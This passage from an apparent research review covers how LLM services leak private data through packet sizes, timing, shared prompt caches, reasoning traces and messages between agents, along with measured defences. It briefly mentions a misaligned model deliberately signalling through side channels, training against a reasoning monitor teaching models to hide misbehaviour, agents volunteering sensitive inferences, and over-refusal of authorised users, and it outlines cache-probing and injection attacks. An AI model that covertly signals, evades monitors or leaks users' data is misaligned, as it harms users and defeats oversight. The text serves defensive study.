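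McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that the projections extrapolate well beyond their test data and that "conservative interpretation is warranted", but they also give reasons why a real observer might do better. In a separate experiment with 121,111 recorded conversations, the classifiers kept improving with more training data. Longer conversations would probably reveal more than single questions, and an observer could wait until the same user had triggered several alarms. Of these reasons, waiting for repeated alarms matters most for the false-alarm problem, because even an unreliable alarm can help the observer decide whom to watch next.

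### Padding, batching and dummy packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. Random padding adds meaningless text of varying length to each message. Batching holds tokens back and sends several together. Packet injection mixes dummy packets into the stream at random intervals. Their summary uses GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that was easy to attack and hard to defend:

| Defence | AUPRC without it | AUPRC with it | Cost |
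|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Batching, five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Packet injection | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Batches of five tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. GPT-4o mini was an exception, which McDonald and Bar Or couldn't explain. Packet injection reduced the score a classifier could reach using only message sizes from 90.0% to 72.1% for one of xAI's Grok models, but made no difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Batching didn't always protect actual products either. Alibaba's Qwen models already sent an average of 4.4 tokens at a time, yet classifiers still scored at least 99% on them.

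Although padding lowered the attack's score by only four or five points, McDonald and Bar Or judged that it probably reduced the attack below the level of a practical risk. This is plausible, because even a few more false alarms sharply lower precision when the topic is rare. At a ratio of 10,000 other conversations to each one on the topic, a single false alarm in their test set lowered precision to 10.5% or less. But they did not publish projected precision for the padded traffic, which would have tested this more directly.

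Like random delays in covert-channel theory, random padding blurs the signal without removing it. Sending packets of one size at a fixed rate would remove the signal, but McDonald and Bar Or preferred packet injection because a fixed rate would make text reach users more slowly.

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025 and published their results in November. By then OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had all deployed protections. OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation" to its streamed messages, filled with random text of varying length, and Microsoft copied this for the models it hosts. Mistral added a similar field called "p". Other providers declined to act, and several never replied. The published results all predate these fixes.

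Microsoft also advised worried users to turn streaming off. A reply that arrives all at once exposes only its total size and the time it took. But Tianchen Zhang, Gururaj Saileshwar and David Lie showed in 2024 that an observer can estimate the number of tokens in a translation from the response time, and that this number can indicate the target language.

### Where the protection stops

A developer can pad only the traffic it sends. Zhang and colleagues surveyed seven common ways of deploying a model and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. Many other companies build chatbots on a developer's API. The API may batch or pad its messages, but standard website software then unpacks them and sends the text to the user one token at a time. In the earlier clinic example, a stranger on the son's Wi-Fi network would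 still see the length of every token even if the developer had padded everything it sent to the clinic's server.

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to pick a conversation's topic out of ten. On OpenAI's GPT-4o API, which put about two tokens in each packet, it picked the right medical topic 73% of the time. When they built a chatbot on the same API with a popular website framework, its accuracy rose to 92%. On DeepSeek's own chatbot, which had no defence, it was 98%.

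They then tried to recover whole conversations. The attacker uses the same service as the victim and first collects a library of conversations and the traffic they produce. Given the victim's traffic, the attacker retrieves the closest matches and uses a language model to write a similar reply whose token lengths fit that traffic. A second model generates a prompt that might have led to that reply. The attacker sends this prompt to the service, checks whether the resulting traffic resembles the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times. Attacking 1,200 conversations cost about $55 in fees and took 150 hours of computing on the researchers' own processors.

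Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95%, but they count an attempt as successful if the recovered conversation is at least 50% similar to the original. This threshold is easy to meet on their medical data, where every prompt asks the model to choose a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. Before the system recovered anything, the prompts it retrieved from its library already scored 0.943 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the victim's prompt. After three rounds, the scores ranged from 0.937 to 0.962, so the attack barely improved on the retrieved prompts.

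The replies in the legal data are better evidence. For DeepSeek's chatbot, character-by-character similarity rose from 0.42 for the retrieved examples to 0.90 for the recovered reply, so an attacker could read something close to the original. For the GPT-4o API it rose only to 0.49, and similarity of meaning fell slightly. The attack recovers text well when the attacker can see the length of every token, but poorly when tokens are sent in pairs. Both results assume that the attacker knows which application the victim is using and can collect thousands of similar conversations from it.

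The same researchers simulated stronger defences against the topic classifier. Adding enough dummy packets to raise the total by 20% lowered accuracy by an average of two percentage points, while adding enough to double the total lowered it to between 12% and 39%. The researchers also simulated bad network conditions by dropping 10% of packets and shuffling another 10%. Accuracy on medical conversations then fell to 16% for the GPT-based chatbot but stayed at 98% for DeepSeek's.

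### Identifying the model and the task

Most of these attacks used different data and different assumptions, which makes them hard to compare. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, published a common set of recordings in September 2026. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, and recorded a further 2,838 runs in which teams of two to five agents worked on a shared task. The accuracy figures in their summary are somewhat higher than those in their detailed results:

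| What the observer guesses | Options | Random guessing | Summary figure | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is answering | 10 | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| What category of prompt the user sent | 6 | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4%, from reply traffic alone |
| What task a team of agents is doing | 10 | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% to 86.0% |

The size of *bursts*, uninterrupted runs of packets travelling in the same direction, revealed the most about which model was replying. Pouryousef and colleagues estimated the mutual information between burst sizes and the model's identity at 3.02 bits, out of a possible 3.32 for ten equally likely models. The smallest burst hardly varied from one reply to the next but differed between most of the models. This suggests that the observer was partly detecting fixed bookkeeping data that the server attached to each model's replies, not just differences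 in how the models write.

The results for teams of agents matter more for the choice of defences, because padding each message doesn't change how many messages there are or when the agents send them. Pouryousef and colleagues removed every feature based on size, as ideal padding would, and could still identify the task 54% to 59% of the time from timing, pauses and the order of messages. A team that writes code sends messages in a different pattern from one that negotiates a price. An observer who could see only one agent's traffic identified the task 66.5% of the time when the agents all talked to one another, and 78% of the time when a central planner coordinated them.

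All these figures come from a *closed-world* test, in which the observer knows that every recording belongs to one of the listed options and has examples of each. A real observer would also meet models, prompts and tasks outside that list, and would have to recognise them as unfamiliar. The traffic was also unusually clean, because the researchers ran every model on their own server and used the same small model for all the agents in the team experiments. When they trained the classifier on one way of organising the team and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

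### Using the same signals to audit agents

Packet sizes and timing could also help defenders. A company could use them to learn what AI agents are doing on its network without reading its employees' conversations, and the network records this traffic whatever the agent writes in its transcript. In October 2026, Li, Gao and colleagues tested this idea in *ANT* with recordings of 3,114 agent runs. Most were ordinary work such as coding and answering questions, but 416 involved cyberattacks that the researchers staged in isolated environments.

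All 13 methods tested separated malicious runs from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy, but a program that called every run harmless would have scored 90.4%, because the test set contained 189 harmless runs and only 20 malicious ones. Seven of the methods missed more than half the malicious runs, and one found only three of the 20.

Deep Fingerprinting, a method originally developed to identify the websites people visit over encrypted connections, did much better, catching 17 of the 20 with two false alarms. But rare events are a problem for defenders, just as they are for eavesdroppers. If one run in 1,000 were malicious, those rates would produce about 12 false alarms for every real detection. A security team might accept that if each alarm led only to a quick look at the transcript.

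Four of the methods caught nearly every attack on a website, because scanning a site and probing it for weaknesses creates distinctive traffic, but they caught none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a restricted environment. Li and colleagues explain that such runs look like normal programming from the outside because the malicious part is in the encrypted text. Traffic records can therefore show that an agent contacted something unusual, but they are much weaker evidence of what it wrote.

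### How a shared cache reveals another customer's prompt

The attacks so far need somebody on the network path. Another group of attacks needs only an ordinary customer account.

Before a model writes the first token of its reply, it processes the whole prompt. For each token, it computes numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. These numbers depend only on the token and those before it, so two prompts that begin with the same words have the same keys and values until they diverge. Most serving software stores the numbers in a *prefix cache*, also known as a KV cache, and reuses them instead of recomputing them when a new prompt starts the same way as an earlier one.

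Caching the opening of a prompt noticeably shortens the wait for the first token of the reply. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, ran a small Qwen model on a data-centre chip and sent it prompts that shared their first 2,119 tokens. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the opening was not in the cache and 32.8 when it was. With a shared opening of 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds. On a laptop with different software, they were 1,861 milliseconds without the cached opening and 173 with it. The data-centre times come from the server's own counters, so a distant customer's measurements would also include variable network delay.

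If customers share one cache, a customer who gets a fast reply can infer that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. An attacker can work out the other person's prompt piece by piece by trying one continuation after another and timing the replies. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen et al., 2025) summarises three demonstrations. PromptPeek recovered entire prompts with 95% success, using 148 to 306 requests per token. EarlyBird succeeded 89% of the time with about 113 requests per token. InputSnatch, which also attacked caches that reuse whole answers to similar questions, succeeded between 43% and 100% of the time, depending on the area of law that the prompts concerned.

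Some newer software makes this kind of reconstruction much harder. The current version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, compares prompts in blocks of 16 tokens by default and no longer offers single-token blocks. An attacker who knows nothing about a block would have to guess all 16 tokens at once, from about 10⁸³ possibilities.

Addagada points out that this does not protect prompts built from a template. Suppose a bank's software always asks the model to show the transactions for a certain account in a certain month. An attacker who knows the wording has to guess only the eight-digit account number, which has 100 million possibilities instead of 10⁸³. Checking whether the bank has recently looked up a particular account takes a single request. Similarly, if a clinic fills in a standard form for every appointment, an attacker could confirm with one well-chosen guess that a named patient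 had a visit for epilepsy, even with larger blocks.

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) notes that the time for an uncached request varies with server load, so a single slow reply is weak evidence. An attacker can compensate by repeating the test. Chu and colleagues argue that attackers don't need exact times, only enough measurements to tell two overlapping distributions apart. A busy server therefore makes the attack take more measurements but doesn't rule it out. Load could protect a single check on one account more than a long reconstruction, because the first request caches the attacker's own guess and can make repeats fast even if the guess was wrong.

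### When speed depends on content

*Speculative decoding* makes the pace of a reply depend on its content. A fast method drafts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one step, keeping the draft up to the first token it rejects. The reply therefore advances several tokens at a time when the text is predictable and one at a time when it is unusual. An eavesdropper sees this as larger and smaller groups of packets. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) showed that a network observer can use such variations to distinguish between prompts.

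Zhang and colleagues tested how much the grouping of tokens reveals without any information about length. With speculative decoding of up to six tokens, their classifier identified the medical topic 78% of the time and the legal topic 65% of the time. For DeepSeek's models, which predict several tokens at once in a similar way, it scored 73% and 55%. For GPT-4o, it scored about 11%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

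This explains why padding protects some services far better than others. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, padding left the attacker with only what the grouping reveals. That would be almost nothing for GPT-4o, but still enough to identify most medical topics discussed with DeepSeek. A service that uses speculative decoding has to hide the timing of its messages as well as their sizes, for example by releasing tokens at a steady pace. It would then lose some of the speed it gains from speculative decoding.

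### Closing the cache channel

The simplest remedy for cache attacks is to give each user a separate cache. Users then can't detect one another's prompts, but the server has to process a shared opening, such as an application's standard instructions, again for each user. Chu and colleagues found that this increased the time to the first token by 2% to 9% on a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8% to 39% on one with 70 billion.

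KVGov, Addagada's design, achieves the same separation by changing the labels of cache entries. The server mixes a secret value for each user into the label of the first block, and every later label depends on the one before it. Two users who send identical prompts therefore get different labels and never match each other's entries. Computing the secret value takes about a millionth of a second, and vLLM already has a setting that works this way.

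Addagada tested the defence only in simulation. Attack success fell from 100% to 0%, but Addagada acknowledges that both numbers follow from how the simulation is built. The security argument rests on the cryptography. The simulated results for weaker defences are more informative. Emptying the cache at the end of each session still left PromptPeek with a success rate of 19.5%. Adding random noise to response times almost stopped PromptPeek but did nothing against InputSnatch, because the simulation modelled that attack as checking directly whether an entry was in the cache.

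Separating users' caches wastes the most computation on text that is not secret. Addagada proposes adding the user's secret value only where the private part of a prompt begins, so that all users can still share the cached standard instructions before it. For a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, this would keep an estimated 93% of the time saved by caching. Nobody has yet measured this on a running system, and somebody would have to decide where the private part begins.

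SafeKV, built by Chu and colleagues, tries to decide automatically which cache entries can be shared. It treats every new entry as private until a series of checks finds nothing sensitive in it. Simple rules look for things like email addresses, a small language model reads what the rules let through, and the main model settles doubtful cases. If a shared entry later attracts suspicious requests, SafeKV makes it private again. It added up to 41% less delay than separate caches did. In more than 94% of the periods when an attacker was probing, the attacker could not reliably tell cached prompts from uncached ones.

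The remaining few percent matter because SafeKV depends on recognising what is sensitive. The small model was right about 97% of the time on short texts, but only about half the time on longer ones where the meaning depended on context. Using a strong main model raised accuracy on the longer texts to over 90%, but SafeKV does this only when the small model's confidence is low, and a small model can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

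Mirage instead leaves the cache shared. It counts how many different continuations people have tried after a sensitive opening. Once there are too many, it delays replies so that a cached prompt appears to take as long as an uncached one. It delays every token by the same amount, because delaying only the first would release the next few in a telltale burst. The server has already finished the work, so it can handle other requests during the delay. Yan and Zhang report that Mirage reduced three published attacks to nearly random guessing on three models. They also report that separate caches slowed the typical first token by about 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters.

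| Defence | What an outsider can still learn | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache or secret label for each user | Nothing about other users' prompts from exact-match caches | Everyone whose prompts share an opening with other users' |
| Selective sharing (SafeKV) | Whatever the checks wrongly classify as harmless | Mostly users who send sensitive prompts |
| Delayed replies (Mirage) | What the first few guesses reveal | Users of a sensitive opening that somebody is probing |

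Mirage depends on an attacker needing many guesses to recover a secret. A long private document does take many guesses, but one can be enough for Addagada's bank account or the clinic's epilepsy patient. The small message criterion was meant to catch short leaks like these. Yan and Zhang don't claim to hide what the earliest guesses reveal, so separating users is safer for short, predictable secrets, even though it is less efficient.

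Some caches reuse an answer when a new question is similar to an old one. Using a secret label to separate exact-match caches doesn't protect these caches, because the label doesn't make two questions less similar. Addagada concludes that similarity-based caches need a separate index for each user.

### Accidental leaks and deliberate signals

The experiments on sizes and timing described here all studied side channels, which leak information unintentionally, and the attackers were eavesdroppers or other customers. None of the experiments tested whether a misaligned model could signal through these channels on purpose. To do that, the model would need to know how its text becomes packets and have an accomplice watching the network.

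The measurements give some indication of how much information such a model could send. Zhang and colleagues picked the right topic out of ten 98% of the time for DeepSeek's chatbot, which amounts to about three bits from a single reply if the topics are equally common. Those replies were not written to be told apart, so a model that chose its replies to be distinguishable could send at least that much.

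## Benchmarks of leaks in reasoning traces and between agents

The companies that run an AI system, and sometimes its users, can read much of its intermediate output directly, whereas an eavesdropper on the network has to infer text from its length and timing. To measure what these companies and users could learn, researchers plant private data where a model will find it, give the model a task that needs little or none of that data, and check whether the data appears anywhere in what the model writes.

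A benchmark's results depend partly on how it searches for leaks. Looking for exact copies of the planted text causes few false alarms but misses paraphrases, so some researchers have a second language model judge whether a passage reveals the data. Neither method is likely to find data that a model has deliberately disguised, so these benchmarks mostly measure accidental leaks, along with some simple attacks.

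### Placeholders that models ignored

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested models as personal assistants with access to a user's data. They invented 20 people with 26 pieces of personal information each, such as age and health conditions, and eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. Each of the 4,160 prompts combined one person's profile with one situation and asked for one piece of information. Whether the model should share it depends on the situation, because a doctor needs to know a patient's age but a restaurant doesn't. In each prompt, they also told the model to replace personal data in its reasoning with placeholders, such as the word "age" in brackets.

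The models mostly did not follow this instruction. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in at most about 1% of their traces, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5%. Between 19% and 78% of each model's traces contained at least one piece of real data, and for six of the models the share was about half. The models with the lowest and highest shares, s1 and s1.1, are the same size and come from the same base model, so how developers train a model to reason may matter more than its size.

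To find out why this happens, the researchers read 100 traces that contained private data. In about 75% of cases, the model had written down the value it was thinking about. For example, when asked for the user's age, it began by noting that the user was 34. Leaks in final answers had more varied causes. The most common, at 40%, was misjudging what the situation called for, while only 9% came from reasoning that ended up in the answer. Removing private data from the reasoning would therefore not address most causes of leaks in answers.

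When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers with a leak fell by an average of 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning traces with private data rose by 12. Two of the models also became less useful because they withheld more information that they should have shared.

The researchers then tried anonymizing the reasoning traces. After each model finished reasoning, another model replaced every private value in the trace with a placeholder, and the original model wrote its answer from the edited trace. On average, the models shared 8 percentage points less of the information they should have shared, and the share of answers without a leak rose by only 3 points. Four models shared 12 to 15 points less of the appropriate information and QwQ-32B shared 2 points less, while DeepSeek-R1 shared 5 points more. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1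 usually took personal data from the original prompt rather than from their reasoning, so editing the trace changed little. The other models seem to have used the private details in the trace to reach their answers.

The private data in these traces was already in the prompt, so an operator who reads them learns nothing new. The risk is that someone else will read them. This can happen by accident when a model continues reasoning in its visible answer, which the tested models did 5.5% of the time on average and one did 26% of the time. In another test, a simple prompt injection aimed at the reasoning was compared with a similar attack on the prompt, and in 25% of cases it extracted at least one more private detail. Green and colleagues tested only open-weight models, because most commercial developers hide the full trace.

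### When the answer is clean and the reasoning is not

Even a summary of the reasoning can reveal a secret. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), Sam, Robey and colleagues gave each model a confidential fact and a password. They told it to reveal the fact only to users who supplied the password, and never to reveal the password itself. They wrote 500 such scenarios, each with one request that included the password and one that did not.

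Six of the seven commercial models never revealed a secret in their answers to users without the password, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so once in 500 requests. These low rates were partly due to excessive refusals, since GPT-4o also turned away 17% of users who had the right password. Gemini 2.5 Flash never leaked secrets in its answers, but it often revealed the password in the reasoning summaries that Google provided to customers. In one scenario, a user asked for a secret campfire story and said they had forgotten the password. The model refused in its answer, but the summary above it contained both the story's title and the password.

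Reasoning traces were not available for OpenAI's models, so the absence of leaks in their answers doesn't show whether their reasoning contained any. Sam and colleagues suggest hiding traces in sensitive applications. They also recommend checking passwords with ordinary software outside the model, and perhaps not giving the model the confidential information.

Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, ran a larger test in November 2026 that resembles the clinic example. An assistant for a hospital, tax office or similar organisation receives three people's records and a rule that the logged-in user may see only their own. The user then tries to get at somebody else's record, for example by asking for it directly, requesting a summary of all the records, or asking the assistant to correct a wrong number. The test had 630 requests in six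 languages. The study compared two sizes of Apertus, an open Swiss model, with ten models from five other families. For the eight model versions that could reason, the results for replies that finished within the length limit were:

| Model | Leaked in the answer | Leaked only in the reasoning | Leaked in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% | 87% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75% | 13% | 89% |
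| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Apertus 70B | 51% | 20% | 73% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0% | 49% | 50% |

The share of replies that leaked only in the reasoning ranged from 3% to 49%. This share can be low because the answers leak. Most of Apertus 8B's answers revealed the record, so only 7% of its replies leaked in the reasoning alone. Olmo 3.1 32B Think is the clearest example of a model whose answers would pass a check for leaks but whose reasoning would fail. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 8B lowered the share of answers that leaked from 55% to 42%, but the share of replies with a leak in either the reasoning or the answer rose to 65%.

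Explicitly telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce these hidden leaks in any model that Otroshi Shahreza tested this way. Some models repeated other people's records even when the question was unrelated to those records. Olmo 3 7B Think did this in 32% of replies when a user asked about the deadline for a form.

Some systems keep earlier reasoning in the model's context, so it can also resurface later in a conversation. To test this, Otroshi Shahreza removed the other person's record after the first reply, leaving it only in the reasoning, and had the user ask what the assistant had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22, while larger models almost never did. The numbers are small, but in these cases information leaked from hidden reasoning to the user without anyone breaking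 into a log.

### Answers that leak without naming anything

Some answers, such as "yes", can disclose a secret without containing the names, numbers or medical terms that a filter looks for. Apertus 8B correctly answered 93% of yes-or-no questions about whether another person had a particular diagnosis.

Refusals can also disclose information. Otroshi Shahreza asked models whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, then repeated the question after changing only the diagnosis in that person's record. This resembles the noninterference test from covert-channel theory. Qwen3 32B failed because it refused to answer for 75% of people with a psychiatric diagnosis but only 25% of people without one. For most people without a diagnosis, it simply answered "no".

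In this test, half the people had such a diagnosis, but three in four refusals concerned people who had one. A user who received a refusal could therefore raise their estimate that the person had a diagnosis from 50% to 75%. This happened because the model looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse, as its reasoning showed. Refusing every such question before looking at the record would avoid the problem, because the refusal would no longer depend on the diagnosis. Releasing every reply on a fixed schedule closes a timing channel for the same reason.

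### Attempts to clean the reasoning

Researchers disagree about how well instructions work. Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, found that prompts substantially reduced personal data in the reasoning of the most capable models, while weaker models needed extra training. Neither method made the models much less useful. These findings may be compatible with the failures that Green and colleagues and Otroshi Shahreza found, since most of the models they tested were much weaker than the best available at the time. But nobody has tested the same prompts on the same range of models, so the results could also differ because of the wording of the instructions or the kinds of data.

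Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, treated the leaks as a general failure to follow instructions. They trained six small models to follow instructions about how to reason, such as using bullet points or the voice of Albert Einstein. None of the training examples concerned privacy. Training that improved instruction-following in the reasoning tended to worsen it in the answer, so they used one set of trained adjustments while the model reasoned and another while it wrote its answer.

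The models then kept private data out of their output more often. Privacy scores rose by an average of 22 percentage points on the password test, where one model gained 52, and by 23 on realistic chatbot conversations. This supports the idea that the models could already keep secrets while reasoning but had never learned that instructions applied there. However, some models became less useful at their tasks, and the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters.

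Filtering the trace after the model writes it avoids retraining the model. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compares several filters, including fixed rules, a small program trained to recognise personal details, and large language models acting as judges. Claude Opus found the largest share of leaks, but the small program gave better protection when the scoring gave more weight to the most sensitive kinds of data. Both did badly on some models' styles of reasoning, including DeepSeek-R1's, so a filter that works for one model may need to be retested on another.

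Cleaning reasoning traces can also reduce safety, because developers read them for signs of misbehaviour. Puerto and colleagues cite evidence that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide misbehaviour rather than stop. They argue that their own method carries less of this risk because it rewards the model for following the user's instructions and uses no monitor. They did not test whether traces from the retrained models remained as informative to a reviewer.

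### What encrypted traces contained

Customers' software stores the encrypted reasoning with the rest of each session, so anyone who shares a session may share it too. In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues described a weakness that let them read encrypted reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*). They applied it to sessions that developers had published on the code-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face.

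Researchers recovered 315,320 blocks of reasoning from 6,708 sessions. Only 0.3% of blocks contained private information, but sessions averaged 47 blocks, and 4.9% of sessions contained at least one real sensitive item. Sessions from real users, rather than benchmark runs with invented people, contained 62 API keys (codes that give software access to an online service), 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys and 30 personal email addresses, along with names and postal addresses.

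Most of this information was also public in plain text. Of 704 items from real users' sessions, 640 appeared in the visible part of the conversation, which the developers had published. The model may have drawn the other 64 from its memory of earlier sessions, or the user may have deleted them from the readable text before sharing it. Neither an ordinary scan for secrets nor the people who published these 64 items could have found them.

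Attempts to remove secrets sometimes produced new copies of them. When a user asked an agent to anonymise a session, the model often reread the conversation in its reasoning and listed the passwords or keys it needed to remove. The visible text then looked clean, but the encrypted reasoning block contained the list.

The sample consists of sessions that people chose to publish, so it can't show how common such leaks are in general. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more sensitive data, which is plausible but untested. They relied on a language model to label the leaks and deleted the recovered secrets after counting them. They had no original traces to compare with the recovered text, although its length closely matched the token counts the companies reported.

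The companies acknowledged the report, and the researchers could not repeat the attack afterwards. They recommend that anyone publishing agent sessions remove the reasoning blocks. They also suggest that developers keep reasoning on their own servers, or tie each encrypted block to one user and one conversation so that it is useless elsewhere. Server storage would keep reasoning out of published files, but the developer would then hold a growing collection of sensitive text.

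Encryption protects a reasoning trace from casual readers as long as the keys and the surrounding system stay secure. The trace still contains the data, and the customer can't check what is there. Encryption also doesn't protect reasoning that leaks into an answer or a summary.

### Messages between agents

A system that splits a job between agents creates another set of texts that the user never sees. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah built AgentLeak to measure leaks in these texts. Its 1,000 scenarios are divided equally between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In each one, the system receives a *vault* of private fields and a task that needs only a few of them. The median vault has 29 fields, of which the task needs three. Two experts in the relevant profession decided which fields each task needed.

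El Yagoubi and colleagues define a leak formally. Let V be the vault, A the part of it that the task needs, and C₁ to C₇ the seven channels. A leak occurs if there is a field v in V but not in A, and a channel Cⱼ, such that

sim(v, content(Cⱼ)) > τ

Here sim measures how closely the channel's text matches the field in meaning, and the threshold τ is 0.72. In the clinic example, the patient's name and preferred times belong to A and the diagnosis does not. If the scheduling agent tells the insurance agent that the patient "is being treated for seizures", the text's similarity to the field "epilepsy" should exceed τ, and the run would count as a leak.

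Detecting most leaks required matching by meaning. Of 226 leaks that the researchers classified by type, 184 were paraphrases, such as a statement that a balance exceeds $50,000 in place of the exact amount. In a separate test, searching for planted markers found 8% of leaks. Adding patterns for things like card numbers raised this to 18%, and adding a language-model judge raised it to 93%, with false alarms on 4.8% of harmless passages.

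The researchers ran the scenarios on five models and kept 4,979 runs after excluding 21 that failed. In each run, a single agent did the task, and then a team of two did the same task, with one agent coordinating and the other working. The seven channels did not receive equal attention:

| Channel | How widely it was tested | Share with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, one agent | 4,979 runs | 43.2% |
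| Final output, two agents | 4,979 runs | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 4,979 runs | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 4,979 runs | 46.7% |
| Any of the three two-agent channels above | 4,979 runs | 68.9% |
| Tool arguments | 100 scenarios per model | 62% to 86%, depending on the model |
| Logs | 100 scenarios per model | Generally higher than for tool arguments |
| Tool results and saved files | Demonstration only | No comparable rate |

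The large measurement leaves out tool arguments and logs, even though the software can record them. The smaller samples suggest that tool arguments and logs leak at least as often as messages between agents. The log figures count private data that the system logged from the model's reasoning. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, private data reached the logs in 85% of scenarios and a tool in 74%, so private data sometimes appeared in the model's reasoning but not in the tool call.

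Adding a second agent lowered leaks in the final output from 43.2% to 27.2% but raised total exposure to 68.9%, because the second agent creates channels that a single agent doesn't have. The drop in output leaks may not be due to the second agent itself. El Yagoubi and colleagues note that the coordinating agent received a more structured version of the task, which may have shortened its answers, and that they did not give the single agent the same structure.

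The five models differed widely, though all of them leaked more in messages than in final outputs:

| Model | Final output | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |

GPT-4o leaked less in its output than three other models, but its messages were among the leakiest. All five models date from 2024, and developers have released several generations since, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. However, these messages go unchecked whichever model is used.

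### What "missing 41.7% of violations" means

In 2,076 of AgentLeak's 4,979 runs (41.7%), the final output was clean but a message or the shared memory contained a leak. About 3,430 runs had a leak somewhere, so a perfect check on the final output would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked. AgentLeak's best-known claim is that a check on the final output alone misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs.

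The same figures suggest that checking the messages between agents would help most. A perfect check there would have flagged almost every leaking run, because every run with a leak in shared memory also had one in the messages or the output, and hardly any run leaked in the output alone. This may be specific to a team of two in which one agent passes the whole task to the other.

Imperfect detection doesn't explain the gap between the output and message rates. The researchers call their rates lower bounds because the judge misses some leaks, but the judge also raises false alarms, which push the rates up. If each channel in a run counted as one test, correcting for both errors would lower the output rate from 27% to about 25% and raise the message rate from 69% to about 72%.

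The counting rule matters more, because a run counts as a leak if even one unnecessary field appears, so a phone number counts as much as a full medical record. El Yagoubi and colleagues designed a score that gives sensitive fields more weight, but did not report it for these runs. The 68.8% therefore measures how often agents share too much, but not how much they share.

The role of attackers is also unclear. Half the scenarios included an attack, such as planted instructions or a compromised tool, and the researchers report that 80% of attacks succeeded. In a smaller test without attacks, 28% to 35% of messages leaked, compared with 68.8% in the main test. The researchers attribute this difference to the attacks. But in the main test, messages leaked in 69.3% of the scenarios without any attack and in 66.3% of those with the strongest attacks. Most of the leaks counted as successful attacks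 could therefore be oversharing that would have happened anyway, and the smaller test must have differed in some other way.

The smaller set of scenarios used to compare defences reversed the usual pattern, with leaks in 48% of final outputs and 31% of internal channels. Whether messages leak more than answers therefore depends on the tasks. A filter on the final output still missed the internal leaks, cutting output leaks from 48% to 1% but leaving internal channels at 31%. A prompt asking the agents to respect privacy reduced output leaks to 19% but internal leaks only to 29%.

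The researchers also built a prototype that removed unnecessary fields from messages and memory. In 120 scenarios, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task completion also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most failures occurred when one agent needed information the filter had removed. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, forbidding agents to share any sensitive data cut task completion to between 35% and 65%, so a workable filter has to identify the fields each task needs.

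### Leaks assembled from harmless pieces

AgentLeak checks for leaks of private fields stored in a vault, but an agent can also infer a private fact that no single source contains. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge in a bank statement, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. It then writes in the report, which goes to the employee's manager, that the employee may be looking for another job.

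A case counts only if its conclusion is sensitive and some combination of two or more tool results supports it, but no single result is enough. The benchmark contains 1,000 such cases. Each was built by starting from a sensitive conclusion and splitting the evidence for it among two to five tool results. Each of those results also contained something the task required, so an agent couldn't avoid the evidence by skipping a tool. The task never required the conclusion.

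In the revised version of the benchmark, six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 98.0% of the tasks but stated or clearly implied the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of their answers. The rate rose from 78.7% when the evidence lay in two tool results to 93.4% when it lay in five, so scattering the evidence did not keep these models from combining it.

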